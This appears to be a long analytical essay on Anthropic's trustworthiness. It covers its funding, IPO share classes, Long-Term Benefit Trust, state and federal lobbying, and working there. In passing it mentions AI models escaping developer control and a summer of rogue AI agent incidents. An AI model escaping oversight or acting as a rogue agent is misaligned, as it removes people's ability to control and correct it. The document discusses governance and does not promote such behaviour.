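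Anthropic announced the revision openly, before any model made it necessary, which is further evidence about whether its leaders are trustworthy. Suppose that, among leaders who revise, trustworthy ones would do it this way with probability 0.8 and untrustworthy ones with probability 0.5. The probability that Anthropic's leaders are trustworthy then recovers from 0.56 to about 0.67. The quiet omissions from the changelog in 2024 would lower it again.

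Yudkowsky's reaction also makes sense on this model. Someone who thought any AI company would drop such a promise under pressure, whoever ran it, should hardly change their opinion of Anthropic's leaders. People who expected trustworthy leaders to keep the promise have the most to reconsider.

The answer also depends on what "trustworthy" means. Some people want leaders who will make good decisions as circumstances change, and a sensible revision barely reduces their trust. Others need leaders who will keep their word even when doing so becomes difficult. For them the relevant row of the table is nearer the top, because Anthropic declined to keep a promise that had become difficult to keep. This second group includes rival companies deciding whether to slow down in return for Anthropic's promise to do the same, and they have good reason to ask for inspectors as well as the promise.

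## Money from technology companies, Gulf states and the stock market

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz's count. Critics fear that its investors can push it to grow faster than is safe. Anthropic says it sold them a share of the profits and almost no control. The filing mostly supports this with respect to votes. But investors can also influence a company through contracts, and several of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it the computing power it runs on.

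### What the technology companies got

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google invested more than $2 billion over several rounds, according to Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table*. Court documents from early 2025 put Google's stake at about 14 percent, with no voting rights. Neither company had a seat on the board. Before the listing, according to loops, ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect four. Britain's competition regulator examined Google's partnership with Anthropic in 2024 and decided it did not give Google material influence over the company.

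The sums have grown enormously since then, and the later deals usually came with a purchase of computing power.

| Date | Investor | Amount | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Amazon | $8 billion | Amazon becomes the main cloud supplier |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion | Anthropic agrees to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| March 2026 | Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | The notes pay the rent on chips |
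| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to $25 billion more | Anthropic agrees to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud |
| In contracts filed October 2026 | Google | $30 billion that can depend on revenue targets | Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud |
| November 2026 | Seven technology companies | $26 billion | Non-voting shares |

Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* is the source for the terms of Amazon's April deal. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Broadcom and Google contracts, which Anthropic had to publish with its S-1. Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent, gives Anthropic no cash, and adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent a year, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion if left unpaid for five years.

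EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes after the share sale. (Rijo also mentions a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake, presumably calculated differently.) At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion, several times the most it has agreed to invest. Amazon therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's growth, although it has no ordinary vote it could use to demand that growth.

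### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Amodei had given reasons to be wary of money from authoritarian states. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI and limit their adversaries' access to advanced chips. When the bankruptcy estate of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares that year, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

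It did not rule out the whole region. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, puts the sale at $884 million, so the company bought more than half. The proceeds went to the estate, not to Anthropic.

In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. OpenAI had already taken money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund.

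Amodei admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also worried that a state that might invest in the next round would have some soft power even without a vote, and could use it to ask for something more dangerous than a financial return, such as large data centres on its own territory. He planned to accept purely financial investments, find out how much he could raise without conditions, and refuse if the investors asked for more.

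He anticipated and answered accusations of hypocrisy. Anthropic had wanted the US government to stop companies from building big data centres in the Gulf, because otherwise each company would gain by being closer to the Gulf states than its rivals were. He saw no contradiction in asking for a rule that binds everyone, failing to get it, and then reluctantly doing what everyone else does.

That is logically consistent, just as people can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. Selling a state shares also differs from building it a data centre, since only the data centre gives it computing power it could seize. But the argument has the same form and the same weakness as Anthropic's later case for version 3 of the RSP. If Anthropic will adopt any practice its competitors use once it has failed to get a rule against it, its objections to a practice don't limit its own conduct.

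At least two Gulf funds invested afterwards. Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026 it named MGX as one of the leaders of a $30 billion round, in which the Qatari fund also took part. Anthropic did not announce how much each fund invested, so outsiders can't tell how much the company depended on their money.

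Gulf money looks less necessary now than it did to Amodei in 2025. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public, more than his rough figure for the whole region. He couldn't have known that investors elsewhere would offer so much, and the Gulf funds may have helped Anthropic attract that money. Nobody has publicly shown that a Gulf investor changed an Anthropic policy. Amodei has continued to warn about authoritarian states, and in a January 2026 essay he included undemocratic countries that host large data centres.

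The memo is still the best-documented case of Anthropic's need for capital changing its conduct, because in it the chief executive stated the earlier moral objection, the new decision and the financial reason for it.

### Growth targets

Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and part of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much a safety delay would cost. If holding back a model for three months made Anthropic miss one of Google's targets, the company could lose much more than three months of sales.

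Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to its amended filing of 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over roughly two decades, so Anthropic doesn't need the money at once, but it does need to become a much larger company.

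Of Anthropic's decisions, keeping zero data retention for business customers fits this pressure best. Zarkesh blamed that decision on competition. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, though revenue rose 47 percent in that quarter. He notes that Anthropic discusses the problems in the S-1. But the pressure seems to have come from customers, and a company with no outside investors would have felt it too.

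But there is also good evidence that Anthropic does not put growth above everything else. It kept its best product, the Mythos models, from general release between February and June 2026, even though it signed the Broadcom and Amazon deals and raised $65 billion from private investors during those months.

Anthropic also has a charitable reason to grow. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund can receive another 2 percent, if the board agrees, each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it still decides who gets the money. The plan is generous, but it also gives altruistic employees another reason to think that Anthropic's growth is good, which is the habit of mind Zarkesh warned about.

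### Dependence on suppliers

Anthropic ran short of computing power in the third quarter and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Largely as a result, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. A supplier that delivered late or renewed on worse terms could do similar damage. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treats this as a risk for shareholders and looks for a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029.

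Anthropic already buys from several suppliers. It is also designing its own chip, and Nathan Calvin counted this against the company. The chip is probably a way both to go faster and to rely less on Amazon and Google.

Nobody has documented a case in which Amazon or Google got Anthropic to weaken a safeguard. They may never have to ask, because they earn money when Anthropic trains and runs larger models, which Anthropic wants to do anyway. Anthropic's dependence on them would matter most if it decided to stop doing so for a long time, because it would still owe its suppliers for computing power it wasn't using to earn revenue.

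### Staff wealth and the duties of a listed company

Staff own a large part of Anthropic, so the people who would have to propose caution may lose money if the company adopts it, but nobody has traced a particular decision by Anthropic to their shareholdings. Some of that wealth is going to charity. Anthropic matches employees' donations, which cost it $2.0 billion in the third quarter.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors don't have to maximise profit, though people often assume that directors of a listed company do. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight they must give to shareholders, other people the company affects and its stated purpose. It protects almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. Directors would therefore be on firm legal ground whether they gave up revenue for safety or safety for revenue.

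Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety-minded donor with that much stock could therefore sue Anthropic for neglecting its mission, but would probably lose because the standard is lenient. Members of the public who own no shares can't sue on this ground, even though the purpose is meant to benefit them.

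Listing has had at least one effect that critics should welcome. A company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks, and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. That warning was plainer than its August risk report, which still rated the risk from automated research as low.

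The S-1 is less encouraging on recursive self-improvement (RSI). As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic presents RSI, or "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A month earlier, Amodei had written that RSI should be pursued very carefully, if at all. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, shareholders could complain after a long pause that Anthropic hadn't warned them.

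So far the stock market hasn't prevented a short delay in training. Amodei announced the delay to the next pretraining run eleven days after the listing, when the shares had already fallen below their offer price. That is weak evidence about how Anthropic would behave over a longer and more expensive delay, but it is the only test there has been.

### Who can vote

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. It lists them on the cover of its S-1, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

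| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent on matters put to shareholders generally | No |
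| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders use their single Class F share to elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not one of these seven founders (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

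Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, about a third of what Amazon and Google own between them. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces their personal reason to seek a higher share price. They can give it away without losing the Class F vote, so they will keep control with very little of their own money at stake. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei casts the votes of two charities that own Anthropic shares, under agreements the charities can't revoke.

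The S-1 warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Investors bought the shares anyway, and Anthropic increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million and priced them above its range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Anthropic evidently did not have to give up control to raise the money. But shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to pay staff and raise further funds.

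### The case that the trust is weak

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued on LessWrong in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it mentioned "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't say how large, and it kept the trust agreement private. Outsiders therefore couldn't rule out that a few big investors could abolish the trust as soon as it opposed them.

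Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. This is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong with nobody to stop them. When it announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke had joined the trust, Anthropic also pointed out that trustees are independent of its management and investors and own no shares in it. At least one employee took the trust seriously enough that its abolition would have been a reason to resign.

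On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed it with the S-1, along with the founders' agreement. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so Stein-Perlman was right to worry that somebody could override the trustees. Amazon and Google cannot, because they hold non-voting shares.

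If all four of their seats were filled, the trust's directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei for refusing to stop a dangerous training run. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and staff pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board once he was back (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Investors would have less influence at Anthropic, but its founders and staff wouldn't need to threaten to leave, because they have a formal way to overrule the trust that elected those directors.

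The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. It left one of its board seats empty from May into October, and during that time its three remaining directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

Another weakness is that trustees can leave to work for Anthropic. In August, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A ban on owning shares does less to keep trustees independent if they can hope for a senior job at the company. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic, but requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would remove doubt about this.

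Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. None of them has made a career of AI alignment, though the astrophysicist advises the government on defence technology and may learn quickly.

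The board has similar gaps. Its safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq usually requires an independent nominating committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most board seats. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, so she helps choose the directors who supervise her and her brother.

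### Whom the structure protects against

The structure gives very strong protection against outside shareholders. Unlike investors in a normal company, they can't replace directors who sacrifice profit. A hedge fund, Gulf state or rival technology company that wanted Anthropic to cut its safety research could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose the vote.

The trust gives much less protection against the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, because their influence comes from contracts. It could elect directors who would refuse a bad deal, but those directors would inherit about $900 billion of commitments that earlier boards approved.

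Anthropic's structure protects least against its own founders and staff. If they come to believe that the company has to go faster, the trustees can object and choose directors who share their view, but a determined majority inside the company could probably get its way. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on whom one trusts. People who think Anthropic's staff and founders are its best safeguard will be glad that investors can't overrule them, while those persuaded by Zarkesh's account of motivated reasoning will object that the structure removes outside pressure but not pressure from within the company.

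The trust gains power once enough founders have left and their special share has disappeared. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a takeover even harder. But the founders are unlikely to leave soon. If Amodei is right that misaligned AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, the most dangerous decisions will come while the founders are still in control.

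## Lobbying and the leaked federal bill

Anthropic's trustees and founders can restrain only Anthropic, while a law also binds its rivals. Supporters therefore hope that a leading company can win better laws than outside campaigners could. Opponents have a harder time calling a rule unworkable when a successful company already follows it.

### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. The original bill would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred.

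In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the proposed agency and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei later said he thought the bill's central idea was good but feared that its precise tests would quickly go out of date, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. That worry is reasonable, and Anthropic had the same trouble with the fixed tests in its own policy. But the worry doesn't explain the objection to enforcement before harm, which matters more if the harm is a catastrophe.

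Anthropic risked little with its letter, which gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement after the company had won many of its amendments. The letter was still friendlier than anything from OpenAI, which opposed the bill. A warmer endorsement might not have saved the bill, because Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, which was not Anthropic's complaint.

Around that time, a former employee wrote in a forum discussion that Anthropic would probably push for better policies than any other AI company, but admitted knowing little about policy. One participant replied that a surprising number of people at AI policy organisations considered Anthropic's policy work mostly unhelpful. Another worried that technical staff, who are supposed to speak out if the company betrays its mission, might not notice a betrayal in its lobbying if they leave policy to colleagues.

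### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, called it more modest than the vetoed bill but reported that AI companies still opposed it because they feared heavier rules would follow. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

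In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Compliance would therefore require little change from Anthropic, and rivals could no longer quietly drop the same practices. Amodei also argued that other large companies could follow these practices because Anthropic had done so while growing fast, an argument no campaign group could have made from its own experience.

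Anthropic's opposition to a federal bill did it more political harm. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress against the bill, which would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this irritated White House officials. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to credit any single lobbyist with the result. But Anthropic opposed the administration on this issue while most of its competitors were courting it.

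SB 53 is the best evidence for the supporters' theory, but the effect it shows is fairly small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If laws follow practice, a company can raise what legislators are willing to require by improving its own practice, but the laws Anthropic helps to pass will seldom require much more of Anthropic than it already does.

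Anthropic has not backed every state bill. After both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, Anthropic's policy staff publicly complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply. In 2026 it took a bolder position on a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, breaking with other large technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

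### Limits on military use

Anthropic's contract dispute with the defence department, now called the Department of War, shows what the company will risk and how much influence it has. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

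Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and its standing with the whole government. It kept its limits, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's stand may have made those limits easier for OpenAI to ask for, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the label in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

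The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money and political favour for a principle, but it also adds to doubts about how much influence a leading company has in Washington.

On 12 June the administration issued an export control directive that restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global AI safety. By the time Anthropic's staff were drafting a federal law, they had seen officials use broad powers against the company twice in a few months.

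### What the leaked draft would have done

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required developers to let independent evaluators check their models for catastrophic risks. Evaluators would have had to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could have paid the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

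The evaluators could certify themselves. Commerce could not set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model unless Congress passed another law.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws affected. Laws on child safety and civil rights would have stayed in force. Anthropic would have given up much of what it had helped to win in California, as well as the kind of evaluation rule under debate in Massachusetts.

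There is a respectable case for a single federal law. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that California was in effect dictating AI development to the whole country, and that bills like SB 1047 were ripe for Congress to override. SB 53 also doesn't require outside evaluators, so a federal duty to use them would have gone further. The exchange could therefore have been good if the federal rules had been strong.

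The draft set a high bar for blocking a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce then had to persuade a federal court with its own case, in addition to anything an evaluator had found. The draft required the court to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

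The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. If a model had a 1 percent chance of killing a million people within the next few years, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, two hundred times the draft's figure of 50, yet a judge could reasonably find that no disaster was imminent. Anthropic took the figures from California law, but SB 53 uses them mainly to define which risks developers must plan for. The draft is much more demanding, because it would make the government prove an imminent risk of that size before it could stop anything.

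Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could have suspended a model, and state legislatures and courts could not have done so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the draft would not have prevented a repeat of the June directive.

### The June framework and the FRONTIER Act

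Critics could compare the draft with the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June and which the draft was meant to turn into legislation. They could also compare it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July.

| | Anthropic's framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
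| Evaluators | Government standards, perhaps licences; ratings and random assignment to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones | Certify themselves | Standards and licences |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them | Commerce must win in court first | Easier than under the draft |
| State laws on frontier AI | Override them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Overridden to a similar extent |
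| State action to suspend a model | No specific ban | Banned on grounds of catastrophic risk | Not banned |
| Security and automated AI research | Covers both | Better than FRONTIER | Weaker |

The draft's court requirement was consistent with the framework, which had listed it as one possible check on government power. But the framework also recommended that Congress leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous law of its own, and the draft overrode state laws. The framework warned that developers might look for "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them", and the draft did much less than the framework to prevent this.

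FRONTIER was a compromise that many safety advocates considered weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an earlier version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a commentary on that version, LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

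Obernolte had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and in 2025 he supported banning most of them and putting almost nothing in their place. But by July 2026 he had publicly backed licensed evaluators. Anthropic's draft therefore had weaker provisions on evaluators than a leading Republican opponent of state regulation had already accepted, which is hard to explain as a concession to Republicans.

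### How safety advocates and Anthropic responded

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He also thought a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, thought a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim thought the timing was especially bad because a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents had made stronger laws politically possible.

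Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer and more conciliatory answer on X.

Cimino explained that policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. It left out some things that the company wanted, including Amodei's proposals on pacing, which were too new to put into legal language. He addressed the main complaints:

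- **State laws.** The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation somewhere.
- **Blocking models.** Courts should apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse such a power, but the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the arrangement to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces.
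- **Thresholds.** It was probably time to reconsider the figures taken from California.

Only the first of these came with a definite promise to change the text. On the other two, Cimino welcomed further dialogue.

Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an ordinary workplace danger doesn't threaten permanent loss of control over the future. Even in workplace cases, he noted, officials can get a temporary order before the employer can respond. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with the company able to go to court quickly. He thinks the government already does this, but in a terrible, improvised way, as its treatment of Fable 5 showed.

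He also thought it mattered that the draft was only an opening position. Anthropic was circulating it as late as September, and legislators negotiate from the text they are given. If the company best known for worrying about AI asks for a weak law, its competitors can easily present anything stronger as extreme.

Amodei had already accepted responsibility for the draft in his reply to Calvin. On 7 December he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach and that his team had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described the result as something short of a formal bill, acknowledged mistakes in the process, and said he had not read the text.

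### Self-interest or poor supervision?

The draft could have been an attempt to protect Anthropic's business, or a clumsy compromise that its leaders failed to check. Mowshowitz leans towards the first explanation, writing that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Hashim agrees that the draft reads like the work of a company that a capricious government has targeted.

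The direction of the changes is the best evidence that they were deliberate. If staff had been careless in translating the framework, some of their mistakes should have made the rules stricter, but most of the known differences favoured developers. Anthropic also had a motive, since it was about to sell shares and a government power to block its models would have threatened its revenue. Its objection to enforcement before harm occurs goes back to SB 1047, which suggests that the changes reflect a settled preference.

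Fear of government abuse can't explain every provision in the draft. It is a good reason to involve a court, because the June directive showed how abruptly officials could act. It does much less to justify letting evaluators certify themselves, though a hostile administration could conceivably refuse licences to those it disliked.

Other facts fit poor supervision better. If Anthropic had secretly wanted a weak law, it would have been foolish to publish a stronger framework four months earlier and give its critics a standard to judge it by. The draft's provisions on security and automated research went further than FRONTIER's and would have burdened Anthropic too. Anthropic promised a revision within days. By the end of November, Amodei was calling for laws to require embedded evaluators and a waiting period for new models, both of which would burden Anthropic far more than anything critics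 had asked it to restore.

His statement that he had not read the draft supports this reading too, but he is an interested party and made the statement more than seven weeks after the leak. It is also somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier explanations. The spokesperson had defended the draft's contents, and Cimino had called it a translation of the company's published ideas, without suggesting that anyone had exceeded their instructions.

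Both readings are probably partly right. Anthropic was publicly asking for stronger rules, and poor supervision explains how such a text still reached Congress under its name. The gaps in the text mostly helped developers, which self-interest can explain even if nobody ordered it. Lawyers and lobbyists who had spent months defending Anthropic against the government would naturally notice how a law could hurt the company, and might easily miss how it could fail to stop a dangerous model.

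This explanation reflects better on Amodei than deliberate deception would, but it should still worry supporters. Many of them trust the company because they trust him, and he did not read the text setting out what Anthropic wanted from Congress. The technical staff, whom supporters also rely on, were even less likely to see it. Outsiders found the problems only because somebody leaked the draft, and they can't tell whether Anthropic's other private requests to legislators match its public ones.

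The damage to legislation seems limited so far. By 4 December Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, reported that none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. On that issue, all three were more protective than the draft Anthropic had circulated in September. Some offices had asked Anthropic for legislative language, so it had the access that supporters hoped for, but it used that access to propose weaker rules than it had recommended in public.

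## Whether safety-minded people should work at Anthropic

Some people join Anthropic partly so that someone who fears AI will be there when its leaders make a bad decision. But the leaked bill showed that employees don't always see the decisions leaders make.

Someone with the right skills has roughly three options: safety work at Anthropic, capabilities work there, or work outside the company for an independent research group, a government body or a campaign for stricter laws. Since autumn 2026, a few people have also been able to combine inside and outside work as embedded evaluators.

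### Safety work and capabilities work

Many critics accept safety work at Anthropic but reject capabilities work there. Even Samin, who thinks the company makes everyone more likely to die, makes this distinction. Good capabilities work speeds up the race, while safety results can help every developer once Anthropic publishes them. Safety work there could therefore be worth doing even if the company shouldn't exist.

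Others reject the distinction. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says that several promising software engineers have asked whether to work at a frontier developer, and that the answer is always no. The writer argues that these companies mainly speed up capabilities progress, and that none of them is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. But this argument is about the companies as a whole, so it doesn't show that a particular safety job does harm.

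Three narrower arguments do apply to individual jobs. Safety methods can make models easier to sell, as training on human feedback did. Research into dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. And managers can move staff to work they never agreed to do, and staff must then comply or lose their jobs. Managers sometimes also use this power to move staff into safety work, as Anthropic did with engineers in November.

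The hardest case is AI that does safety research. Holden Karnofsky lists training AIs to do alignment research among the useful things a company like Anthropic could do. But an AI that can plan and run alignment experiments can probably run many capabilities experiments too, so the person who trains it may be doing both kinds of work.

A job title is therefore a poor guide. A better test is whether the work would still be worth doing if models never became more capable. Finding a better way to detect deception in today's models easily passes this test, while developing a method that makes agents better at long research projects mostly doesn't.

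### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded. He left in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains the move in unusual detail, and a critic of Anthropic could have written much of it.

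He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve the problem very quickly while people struggle to check their work. He thinks only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it.

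He nevertheless judged that Anthropic was probably good for the world. He thought it was unusually likely to do some valuable things that frontier developers can do better than others, such as studying alarming behaviour in the strongest models and showing the evidence to governments. He felt worse about the field when he imagined it without Anthropic, but warned that this exercise can mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of the company's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would severely damage its business. Three months after he joined, the company dropped its promise to pause even if others didn't, which supports his concern.

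His decision didn't depend on that judgement, however. He accepts that an employee by default strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company usually does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. He thinks some people do good safety work at companies far more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and are right to be there.

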